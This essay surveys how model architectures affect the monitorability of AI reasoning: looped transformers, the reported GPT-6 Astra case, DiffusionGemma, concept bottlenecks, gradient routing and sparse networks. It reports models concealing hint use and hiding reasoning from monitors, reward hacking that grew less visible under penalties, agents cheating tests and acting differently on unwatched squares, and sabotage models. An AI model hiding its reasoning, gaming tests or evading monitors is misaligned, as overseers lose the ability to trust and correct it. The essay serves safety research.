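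This result has at least two possible explanations. Extra passes may have let the model use the hint without writing about it, or they may have made it better at obeying the instruction to conceal. The second explanation would involve control over the text rather than hidden reasoning. Ouro was trained with four passes, so with eight it may not behave like a model that developers had trained to use eight. The logic task, which shows the largest fall, has only 50 questions.

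Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang then compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which loops twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Under the same stress test, Nanbeige averaged 78.8%, and the ordinary models ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. A looped model can therefore be as easy to monitor as an ordinary one. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the loop, because the models also differ in their data, training and ability, and only one of them is looped.

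### The GPT-6 Astra episode

On September 1, 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*).

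Several experts Kahn consulted were less worried about Astra than that other companies might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network added that investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out how OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face that July.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's and that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring written reasoning. Pachocki added that such monitoring might get harder, but for reasons that don't depend on changes to the architecture.

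OpenAI released the model two days after the report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial decrease in monitorability. Astra wrote shorter reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often wrote none or almost none. Most of the gap in monitorability disappeared when the company compared longer chains of thought of equal length, but it remained in two kinds of test. For example, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to some health questions, but the written reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of that opinion.

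The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much Astra could do without writing out its reasoning. It estimated a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on mathematics problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, but cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Astra was also much better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning. For chains of thought of around 1,000 tokens, OpenAI measured a success rate of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for its predecessor.

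There was a limit to what Astra could hide, evidently because it still needed to write out its reasoning on hard enough tasks. OpenAI asked it to solve mathematics problems secretly while it worked on software, choosing problems that took it at least 1,000 tokens to solve. A monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions detected the secret work every time.

The published facts don't settle whether the loops caused the rest. Astra was trained differently from its predecessor and reportedly has a different architecture, and the system card doesn't compare it with a version trained the same way without loops. OpenAI wrote that it was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not explain the increase in Astra's control over its written reasoning, but that statement doesn't cover the increase in what Astra can do without writing. The company also said the two are correlated,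 so an architectural cause of one might affect the other.

The size of the jump suggests that loops were not the only cause. Tripling the passes in Thinking Machines' research model multiplied its horizon by 2.3, whereas Astra's horizon was 8.6 times its predecessor's. The two tests used different tasks and very different models, so the comparison is rough. Training may explain much of the jump. Xu and colleagues' experiments on star-shaped graphs show that models often use much less depth than they have, so better training could greatly increase hidden reasoning without adding layers.

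Pachocki's figure is also hard to interpret. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's architecture or explained how it counts depth, and with a shared cache the figure could depend heavily on the counting method. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a test of multi-step reasoning without written steps, in which Astra's horizon was about four times GPT-5.6 Sol's and seven times GPT-4's. The post concludes that depth, however OpenAI defines it, is a poor guide to how much sequential reasoning a model can do without writing. A later update notes that Astra could use statistical tricks on some of the long but simple tests, which weakens the comparison.

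### Loops compared with extra layers

If depth determines how hard a model is to monitor, recurrence itself may not matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer model. The looped model might be slightly easier to monitor, because both passes use the same weights, which restricts what the network can compute.

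One difference that does matter, according to the same post, is that a developer who wants a deeper ordinary model has to add and train new layers, while someone running a looped model can increase the number of passes with almost no effort. A company might train a model to use many passes, release it with few, and raise the number when a competitor catches up.

Running a model for more passes than in training seems to help some models and not others. Ouro got worse at predicting text, while Thinking Machines' research model kept improving at serial reasoning at twice its training number of passes. A safety assessment made at three passes may therefore not hold at ten. A developer would need to test the model at every number of passes it might later use, and can't enforce a maximum after releasing the weights.

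Developers can still add recurrence to a model that was designed without it. LoopUS, one of the models that Olszowiec and colleagues studied, was made by converting an ordinary language model into a looped one. Wang, Cai and colleagues trained most of their full-bandwidth models as ordinary transformers for the first 75% of the run and then introduced the feedback. A commitment to avoid recurrence therefore has to cover later training as well as the initial design.

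Loops may make it easier to see inside a model. A comment on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests decoding the state after each pass into words and giving the result to a monitor. In an ordinary transformer, a middle layer's state isn't meant for the final step that turns numbers into words. In the looped models that Olszowiec and colleagues studied, every pass ends at the same place in the network as the final pass, so researchers can apply that step directly to the state after any pass. They also found that attention heads keep roughly the same roles from pass to pass, which should make it easier to reuse methods developed for ordinary transformers.

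Such decoding produces a prediction of the next token, which may reveal little about the reasoning behind it. Olszowiec and colleagues cite earlier work that found no clear hidden chain of thought in Huginn. They also cite a test in which the Jacobian lens, the method used to find planned rhymes in Claude, failed at the boundaries between Ouro's passes. Decoded passes might supplement written reasoning, but nobody has shown that they can replace it.

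The number of passes therefore matters less to a designer than what the model carries from one token to the next. An engineer can calculate the depth of a fixed loop with separate caches and compare it with that of an ordinary model. Feeding back hidden states, or using a shared cache of the kind described above, lets the depth grow with the length of the text, even if the model uses only two or three loops.

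### Do loops create search, or hide it?

None of these studies shows that loops cause a network to learn search or acquire a hidden goal. They measured how well looped models perform, how much text they produce, when they settle on a token, and whether a monitor can tell what influenced an answer. Any of these can change in a model that has no goal of its own.

There is a reasonable theoretical case that loops encourage search, because they add steps and share weights between them. The research version of Inkling did better with more passes on GraphWalks, a test of following links outward from a point in a large graph. But the prompt includes instructions to do this search, and the model may do part of it in writing. The better results therefore don't show that the loop runs a search, let alone that the model would search for ways to pursue a goal of its own.

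The argument that loops produce hidden goals is weaker, since storing a goal takes few bits and no extra steps. Inkling's sabotage results fit this view but don't prove it, because Thinking Machines could have detected a goal only if it led to sabotage in its tests. A model might have a goal that those tests gave it no reason to act on.

A better experiment would train looped and ordinary networks of equal effective depth on the same data, then look inside both for plans and the values each network assigns to them. It would have to control for the number of weights, which is difficult because loops are meant to use fewer weights. In the closest existing comparison, Bush and colleagues studied a network with one repeated layer and another with nine separate layers in Sokoban, and found plans in both.

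## Forcing reasoning through readable bottlenecks

Written tokens are useful for safety because they form a bottleneck that people can read, but a narrow bottleneck isn't necessarily readable. A written token carries only about 17 bits. If a designer replaced the vocabulary with 65,536 invented symbols, which carry 16 bits each, and let their meanings form during training, the channel would be slightly narrower but nobody could follow the reasoning that passed through it.

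Ordinary words can also lose their usual meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a transformer can hide a computation undetectably in its text, and they expect that a developer who trained a model to do this would eventually succeed. Narrowing the bottleneck might make the problem worse, because a model limited to few tokens can benefit from packing more information into each one, although Sheffield and colleagues are unsure how strong this argument is. A bottleneck therefore helps only if its contents still mean the same thing to the model as to its readers.

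### Testing whether people can read a channel

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose two ways to judge whether some point in a network is readable. One is to test whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the contents of that point alone. The other is to look at what training rewarded there.

Question tests need cases where researchers already know the answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, uses three kinds. In the first, researchers change the prompt and check whether a reader, usually another language model, can tell that the change affected the model. In the second, they pose a problem with only a few possible solutions and check whether the reader can tell which one the model used. In the third, they set an impossible programming task, so a model that passes the task's tests must have cheated, and check whether the reader can find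 the cheating in the model's reasoning.

A harsher version searches for questions the reader can't answer. In the experiments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, models that had to reason in writing to do a task struggled to do it without a monitor noticing.

A reader can fail for two different reasons. Let Z be the written reasoning and O the model's output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, show that monitoring requires

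I(Z; O) > 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If it is zero, reading Z gives no clue about O. A positive value isn't enough, because the monitor may be unable to extract the information. Reasoning written in a cipher could determine the output completely and still be useless to anyone without the key.

The argument from training is that a language model learns what words mean by predicting human writing, so it should tend to use them as people do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a channel to stay readable if the model was trained to imitate human text or please human readers in that channel, and if other pressures on the channel were weak. They rank the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning as less readable than that of models trained only on human examples and ratings, because reinforcement learning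 also rewards any text that leads to a right answer, regardless of what the text means to a reader.

When the training history leaves doubt, researchers can reword the reasoning and see whether performance drops. A drop suggests the model relied on something other than the ordinary meaning. Sheffield and colleagues cite a related experiment from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in which a base model did about equally well whether it was fine-tuned on the original reasoning or a reworded version. Such a test could miss a model that used a secret code only on rare, important occasions.

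### Redwood's rule for natural-language-rooted nodes

Question and rewording tests need a trained model, but the rule behind Sheffield and colleagues' depth measure does not. It counts a point in the computation as readable, or "natural-language-rooted", if the point meets three conditions:

1. Pretraining taught the model to produce material there that people can understand, which may include code or images.
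2. Virtually every symbol that can appear there got its meaning from that pretraining or has a plain assigned meaning, such as "end of text".
3. No later change makes the model treat the symbols as a different type of data.

They also stress that training must not pass gradients back through the bottleneck. Otherwise, training could nudge its contents towards whatever suits the next layer, whether or not people can understand them.

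LLaDA, a model that writes by repeatedly revising a block of text, has a readable bottleneck between revisions. Each revision takes in ordinary tokens, some of them masked, and returns ordinary tokens. No other information carries over from one revision to the next.

Abstract chain of thought fails the second condition because it gives a language model extra tokens with no set relation to human language. A bottleneck built from a natural language autoencoder, which translates a network's internal numbers into text and back, fails the third. An engineer could use the autoencoder to turn a model's final state into a page of English, decode that page and feed the result into the next step. The page might look like reasoning, but training would have optimized it to reconstruct the numbers, so its words could become an arbitrary code.

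The rule deliberately allows designs whose reasoning becomes garbled during ordinary reinforcement learning, because nobody can predict the garbling from the design. Passing therefore means that the design initially favors readable reasoning, and a developer still has to check the finished model.

The two groups disagree about whether blends of tokens are readable. Some designs feed a weighted average of several candidate words back into the model instead of picking one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the average as readable, since it consists of known words and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because such averages do not appear in pretraining.

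### Written reasoning

*Monitoring Monitorability* finds that, in practical settings, monitors that read a model's reasoning do better than monitors that see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. However, a developer who requires models to reason in text gives up the accuracy gains that full-bandwidth transformers get from feeding hidden states back.

The simplest way to bypass a written bottleneck is to do more reasoning between tokens. Developers can train a model to do in one forward pass what it used to write out in several steps. This doesn't change the model's depth on Redwood's measure, because the network gets no deeper and the tokens keep their meaning, but the model writes down less of its reasoning.

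*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes training a model to end its forward passes early when the next token is easy to predict. The hope is that the model will write out more of its reasoning because it has less room to compute internally. However, the model may well make a hidden decision at one of the harder tokens, where it would still use all its layers.

### Text diffusion

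Google's DiffusionGemma puts the dispute about blended tokens to a practical test. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Each revision passes two things to the next one, the current tokens and a vector for each position:

S = softmax(ℓ / τ) · W_E

Here ℓ holds a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The temperature τ controls how strongly the most likely tokens dominate, and W_E is the table that represents each token as a list of numbers. The vector is thus an average of these lists, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

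*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates a bound on the longest unreadable computation in DiffusionGemma. If the vectors are unreadable, the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model that Google adapted to make DiffusionGemma. If the vectors are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the ordinary model. The higher figure assumes all 48 revisions, but DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16.

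To find out which figure to believe, Engels and colleagues restricted what the vectors could carry. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science when the vectors carried only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only tokens with a probability above 3%. They then compared the remaining tokens with the finished text. Under the 3% rule, more than 85% matched or resembled a word at or near the same position, even in the first revisions. The top-eight rule let through many unrelated tokens late in the process. These were probably noise, but the researchers could not rule out that the tokens carried hidden reasoning.

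A follow-up post, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, found that the single most likely token was mostly enough. Stricter limits had hurt performance largely because the model got stuck repeating a token, and gentler settings with more revisions prevented this. But there were exceptions. For example, when the model was asked for a palindrome made of whole words, its leading candidate was at first a sentence about falling leaves, but it then switched to "All for one and one for all". Deleting the second sentence while it was still the less likely candidate could prevent the switch. Someone reading only the most likely tokens would not have seen that sentence before the switch, even though it consisted of ordinary words.

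DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4 in Guan and colleagues' tests. This may be partly because it wrote its answers in many blocks, one after another, so reasoning that continued from one block to the next had to pass through finished text.

Even when every intermediate state is readable, the finished text can leave out a step. Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the following numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold", so that digit was missing from the final answer.

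The explanation can also come after the decision. In the follow-up post, the model tended to settle its answers to easy problems before its reasoning, and replacing parts of that reasoning with random tokens rarely changed the answers. On problems where the reasoning did affect the answer, the model settled the reasoning first.

Text diffusion is fast, generating text up to four times as quickly on graphics processors according to O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, but it costs accuracy. These results come from the model card, Google's *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it*:

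| Test | DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 69.1% | 88.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2% | 82.3% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1% | 77.1% |
| Tau2 (tasks for agents) | 56.2% | 68.2% |

The loss comes from switching to diffusion, since restricting the vectors to a few likely words cost nothing measurable on top.

Sheffield and colleagues still class DiffusionGemma as a deep model and expect this kind of analysis to work less well as models grow. Engels and colleagues partly agree, warning that a lot of reinforcement learning could make the vectors much more opaque. Their evidence is good reason to treat DiffusionGemma as readable, but for a larger model that nobody has trained yet, it is safer to follow Sheffield and colleagues' stricter rule.

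### Named concepts and invented codes

A concept bottleneck is a layer inside the network that people can read. A model that grades knee X-rays, for instance, might first score named features such as bone spurs, then work out the grade from those scores alone. In a concept bottleneck language model, one layer holds a score for each of many named concepts, and next-token prediction has to pass through these scores. Engineers can read the scores, or change one and see how the text changes.

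The scores can carry more information than their names suggest. A thousand concepts recorded as yes or no carry at most 1,000 bits. If each is a 16-bit number, the layer can carry 16,000 bits, and the model may learn to use the finer digits of the "bone spur" score for something unrelated to bone. Rounding the scores reduces this extra capacity but also discards information that may have helped the prediction.

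The problem is harder for language, because no practical list of concepts covers everything that affects the next word. A designer can accept worse predictions or add an unnamed channel. With the unnamed channel, the model may predict well while the named scores explain only part of what it does. Engels and colleagues' method could be adapted to check for this by restricting the unnamed channel and measuring how much performance falls. A large fall would mean that the model relies heavily on the unnamed channel, which nobody can read.

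Invented codes, as in abstract chain of thought, keep the channel as narrow as text and let the model find its own efficient notation, but readers have to decipher it. Sheffield and colleagues consider a simpler rule that would limit only the number of bits, and so would treat these codes as being as safe as English even if nobody could understand them. They see some merit in the rule because it would catch designs that pass whole vectors, which may start to outperform text well before invented codes do.

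### How training can spoil a readable channel

For example, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task as intended.

Over the run, the model used hacking-related terms 61% less often, while the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The full account is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

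Suppose the run began with 100 shortcuts and their number grew by the same 26%. The model would have mentioned 89 and hidden 11 at the start, and mentioned 80 and hidden 46 at the end. Anyone who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a 61% improvement while the number of hidden shortcuts quadrupled.

This small run did not feed into any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty probably caused the change in wording. The rise in shortcuts could have come from the rest of the training. The network's layout did not change, so a measure of depth would have given the same result before and after.

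OpenAI had seen the same pattern when it deliberately rewarded models for reasoning that a monitor approved of. *CoT Monitoring* reports that a little of this training made agents more capable and better behaved, but too much taught them to hide their intent and keep cheating. It concludes that, to keep the reasoning honest, developers may have to give up the benefits of training it directly, a sacrifice it calls a "monitorability tax".

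*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that even training only on final answers can make a model's reasoning misleading. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning. The paper proposes a remedy for each problem, and together the remedies gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than regular training.

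*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can also make models' reasoning easier to monitor when it rewards verifiably correct answers, even with no reward for monitorability. The gains seem to come from the models settling into narrower and more predictable patterns of reasoning. Training on excessively hard tasks brought almost no gain, and reasoning on harder tasks was consistently less monitorable. This complicates the argument that hard tasks force models to think in the open. Hard tasks may well make models write out more of their reasoning, but a monitor still has to be able to follow it.

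*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier studies conflict on whether reinforcement learning harms monitorability, and looks for the cause in the details of each training process. A developer can't assume that a result from one process will hold for another.

### Training reasoning to be more informative

If training can make a model's reasoning less informative, it should also be able to make that reasoning more informative. Two papers from October 2026 attempt this after a model's main training.

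*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tries three methods. Two train the model on its own reasoning, and the third uses reinforcement learning with rewards based on a monitor's verdicts. Each method generally raised monitorability across several models and monitors, by varying amounts. Researchers can't directly observe what share of the truly influenced answers a monitor catches, so the paper uses two scores, one based on an upper bound for that share and the other on a lower bound. The two scores lead to different conclusions on some individual tasks.

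*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) is more cautious about rewards from a monitor. It requires that training improve even the least readable reasoning (not just the average), leave useful abilities and most other behaviour alone, and not make the model better at manipulating what it writes. The training objective encodes the first two requirements. No objective can guarantee the third, but the method gives the model no feedback from a monitor, so the model doesn't learn which monitor it would have to fool.

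That last requirement is the hardest to test. A model that has only learned what a full explanation looks like could score as well on questions with planted hints as one that has learned to explain itself fully. The better scores are encouraging for everyday monitoring, where most models have no reason to conceal anything, but they are weaker evidence about a model that has such a reason.

### What a hidden goal has to send through

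A written bottleneck is most useful against a hidden goal that takes long, unfamiliar reasoning to pursue. A model looking for a way around a security system it has never seen would probably have to write down some of the steps, but it could do so without stating their purpose. A line about checking which accounts can read a backup server could equally be part of a repair or a theft, so a monitor would have to infer the goal from many such steps and from what the model does next.

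A goal that acts within one forward pass doesn't have to cross the bottleneck. The model might recognize a situation and choose a slightly worse answer, or insert a flaw it knows well into a program, and only the answer or the program would appear as text. A written bottleneck also doesn't prevent a model from tying harmful behaviour to a context, as Anthropic's sabotage models did.

A concept bottleneck inside the network is different in principle, because every forward pass goes through it. A stored goal would have to pass through the named scores too, provided there was no unnamed channel and the scores had no room for extra information. Someone would also need to have named the right concept. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed errors in reward models, and it would add chocolate to recipes. A concept layer might well have shown "chocolate" as the model wrote a recipe,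 but it would also show "chocolate" for an ordinary brownie recipe, so that score by itself would not reveal the model's goal.

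## Separating functions into modules

A concept layer can show that a model is about to add chocolate, but not which weights cause this. If knowledge, planning and goals were each handled by a known part of the network, engineers could inspect, replace or delete that part.

Modules sometimes form on their own during training. Developers can also enforce them by controlling which weights learn from which data, or build them by hand as separate parts with separate jobs.

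### Modules that form on their own

Developers can encourage a network to separate into modules by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes interaction between clusters of neurons. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) cites a 2025 experiment that tried this. The network's circuits (the parts involved in a particular behaviour) became smaller, but the clusters did not become more specialized in particular tasks.

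Mixture-of-experts models have separate parts, called experts, from the start. A small network called a router determines which experts process each token. The router is trained with the rest of the model, and researchers disagree about whether the experts end up with functions that people can identify.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that experts in the open language model OLMoE specialize strongly, some of them in particular groups of abilities. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in ordinary models. It argues that people can treat a whole expert as one interpretable module, partly because the router sends each expert a limited range of related tokens. In the toy models of *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025),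 the router seldom chose the most specialized experts for arbitrary inputs, but in most cases it chose them far more often when the features they specialized in were present.

Other work is less encouraging. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out that researchers mostly measure how often a model uses each expert, which gives little information about what the expert has learned. Assigning roles in advance may not help either. According to *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026), experts with different roles can still learn heavily overlapping representations.

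Overlap is a bigger problem for removal than for inspection. If engineers delete an expert that handles most text about viruses, much of the knowledge could remain in other experts or in the attention layers, which every token passes through.

### Controlling which weights learn

Gradient routing tries to prevent this overlap by deciding in advance where a network will store a topic. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced it as a change to backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each part of a network contributed to an error. For a part v that feeds into later parts u, the routed gradient is

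∂̃L/∂̃v = Σ_u α_vu · ∂̃L/∂̃u · ∂u/∂v

Here L is the loss, and the tildes mark gradients the method has altered. If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. Setting an α to 0 blocks the learning signal along that connection, and engineers can choose different values for different training examples. The choice of α values doesn't change the network's output on the example.

In a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology to a small set of units. Deleting those units at first damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of hazardous biology text. After brief retraining on web text and then on two biology examples, the loss was 0.182 above its original level on the hazardous biology text and 0.032 above it on web text. At least some of the knowledge was in those units, but removing it without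 much damage to other predictions required retraining.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version with researchers at Anthropic. They wanted a model trained on Wikipedia to lack knowledge of biology, so they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feedforward units in each layer for that subject. Training then works as follows:

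1. On an article labelled as biology, the whole network makes its prediction. The program calculates gradients for all the weights, then sets those outside the reserved part to zero, so only the reserved part learns.
2. On some of the articles labelled as other subjects, the program switches the reserved part off before the network makes its prediction. The rest of the network learns to work without it.
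3. On all remaining articles, training proceeds normally and every weight can learn.
4. After training, the engineers set the reserved weights to zero.

The third step lets in biology that the labels missed, such as a passage about bacteria in an article on medicine. Cloud and colleagues suggest that the reserved part tends to absorb this material too. For example, suppose a model has two weights, w_F in the reserved part and w_R outside it. Its output on a biology question is w_F + w_R, and the right answer is 1. Both weights start at 0, and labelled examples raise w_F to 0.9. An unlabelled biology question now produces an error of only 0.1, so it changes w_R a tenth as much as it would have at the start. If the developers had thrown the labelled examples away, w_F would still be 0 and the unlabelled question would change w_R by the full amount.

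Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. With filtering, it would be 100% by definition. Leakage fell as models grew, although the largest model in this test was still tiny.

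To check that the Wikipedia model had really lost its biology, they retrained it on the subject and counted how many biology tokens it needed to match a model that had never lost it:

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| Unlearning applied to a finished model | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
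| Routing, then deletion | 92 million |

Routing made training on general knowledge about 5–6% less efficient.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several removable modules in one model, a method they call GRAM. Each layer computes

h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σ m_i E_i(h_in), for i = 2, …, N

where E₁ is a large core that is always on, each other E_i is a small module for one subject, and m_i is 1 or 0. Their modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, so one training run produced 2⁴ = 16 possible models. Filtering would need a separate run for each.

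GRAM roughly matched filtering when the labels were complete and did much better when half of them were missing. On the removed subjects, the GRAM model predicted text only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. The tests with complete labels covered models of up to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation survives later stages such as instruction tuning. Anthropic, which took part in the work, says it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

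### Removing a behaviour instead of a subject

Unlike virology, an unwanted goal may not have a recognizable vocabulary. Cloud and colleagues came closer to separating goals with an agent on a five-by-five grid that contained a diamond and a ghost. The agent was supposed to reach the diamond, but the trainers could only sometimes see which one it had reached, and the agent could tell which squares they were watching. Agents trained on reward alone learned to avoid ghosts on watched squares and head for nearby ghosts on unwatched ones.

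The researchers then gave the agent two experts and routed each labelled episode to the expert for the object the agent had reached. With the ghost expert turned off, the agent headed for diamonds even on unwatched squares. With 5% of squares watched, it performed about as well as the other methods did with six times as much oversight.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to reward hacking in language models. The researchers added two small sets of weights to a model, a "retain" set and a "forget" set. When a monitor flagged a cheating attempt, only the forget set learned from it, and both sets learned from everything else. The researchers also trained the retain set alone on problems where cheating was impossible. After training, they deleted the forget set.

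In one test, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B had to write a small program that combined given numbers to make a target number, along with a test to check the program. It could cheat by writing a test that always passed, which the monitor caught, or by dropping the rule that each number be used only once, which the monitor missed. When the researchers penalized flagged attempts, the model switched to the second method and used it in about 26% of attempts. With routing, the full model used the first method in up to 38% of attempts, but cheating almost vanished when the researchers deleted the forget set from the model. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training.

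This test provides little evidence about cheating that a monitor misses, because the model had no need to discover the second method while the first still earned reward. But in some smaller experiments, models did use undetectable cheats throughout training, and deleting the forget set suppressed those as well. Ward and colleagues are unsure why. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text mostly updated the reserved weights, but Ward and colleagues did not see such a strong separation in their exploratory tests.

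Routing may remove too much if the forget set learns something useful, or too little if the cheats that the monitor misses are too different from the flagged ones to be learned in the forget set. A model that behaved perfectly in training for the sake of a later goal would be even harder to handle this way, because the monitor would have nothing to flag.

### Networks with few connections

Another approach makes functions easier to trace while still letting training determine where each one goes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code. After each update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. With so few connections per neuron, a network can't easily spread one concept over many of its parts.

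On a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit that chose the right quotation mark to close a string had just 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another circuit decided how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did, even in dense models of similar ability.

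The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. In a later comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this a "terrible cost" that the team accepts because it makes the circuits so clean. Training a sparse model to mirror a dense one only on a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception, would take less computation. In an early trial, researchers changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's internal numbers, which made the dense model far more likely to write the other mark.

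In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights have a describable use. They deleted a weight, had a language model describe where this changed the predictions, and then restored the weight only in the places that fitted the description. If deletion raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10 and this partial restoration lowers it to 2.02, the description recovers 80% of the effect. To pass, a description had to recover at least 75%, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. On new text, about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

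These descriptions explain when a weight matters, but that is far from enough to find a goal. In a comment on leogao's (2025) forum post announcing the OpenAI paper, Daniel Kokotajlo noted that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals presumably involves much more than a couple of neurons and attention channels.

### LeCun's separate cost module

Engineers can avoid having to find the goal by writing it themselves. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a system with separate modules for perception, predicting the world, judging outcomes and choosing actions. In this design, which LeCun (2023) calls "objective-driven AI", a world model W predicts the state that follows each action, and a planner looks for the actions with the lowest total cost:

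minimize Σ_t [IC(s_t) + TC(s_t)], with s_{t+1} = W(s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the predicted state at step t and a_t is the action. The intrinsic cost, IC, is fixed by hand and plays a role like pain or hunger in animals. The trainable critic, TC, learns to estimate future costs. LeCun's case for safety is that the system does only what lowers its cost, so people can steer it by choosing that cost.

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that this leaves the hard part unsolved, because nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a system kind. A cost learned from examples could be wrong in new situations. The planner makes such errors more dangerous, as in Belrose and Pope's hospital example, because it searches for plans with a low estimated cost. Suppose many plans are equally good, and the errors in their estimated costs are random and follow a bell curve with a standard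 deviation of 1. The best-looking of 1,000 plans will then seem about 3.2 units better than it is, and the best-looking of a million about 4.9 units better. Considering more plans therefore makes the problem worse, even if the goal module is exactly where the designers put it.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a forum post replying to Byrnes, suggests changing the architecture and working continually to keep the system's models in line with people's. It accepts that the result would not be provably safe, but argues that no other practical approach would be either. This is a fair defence of the design as a research direction, but it doesn't support the claim that a separate cost module makes a system safe.

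### Bengio's predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, proposes leaving the goal out altogether. Bengio et al. (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data and estimates how likely each one is. An inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities, and keeps no memory between questions. In symbols, if D is the data and T a theory, the probability of answer Y to question X is

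P(Y | X, D) = Σ_T P(Y | X, T) P(T | D)

This formula does not depend on the system's preferences. Given the data and starting assumptions, each question has one correct probability, so an honest predictor has little freedom to influence events through its answers. Another AI system could propose actions, and the Scientist AI could block those it estimates are too likely to cause harm.

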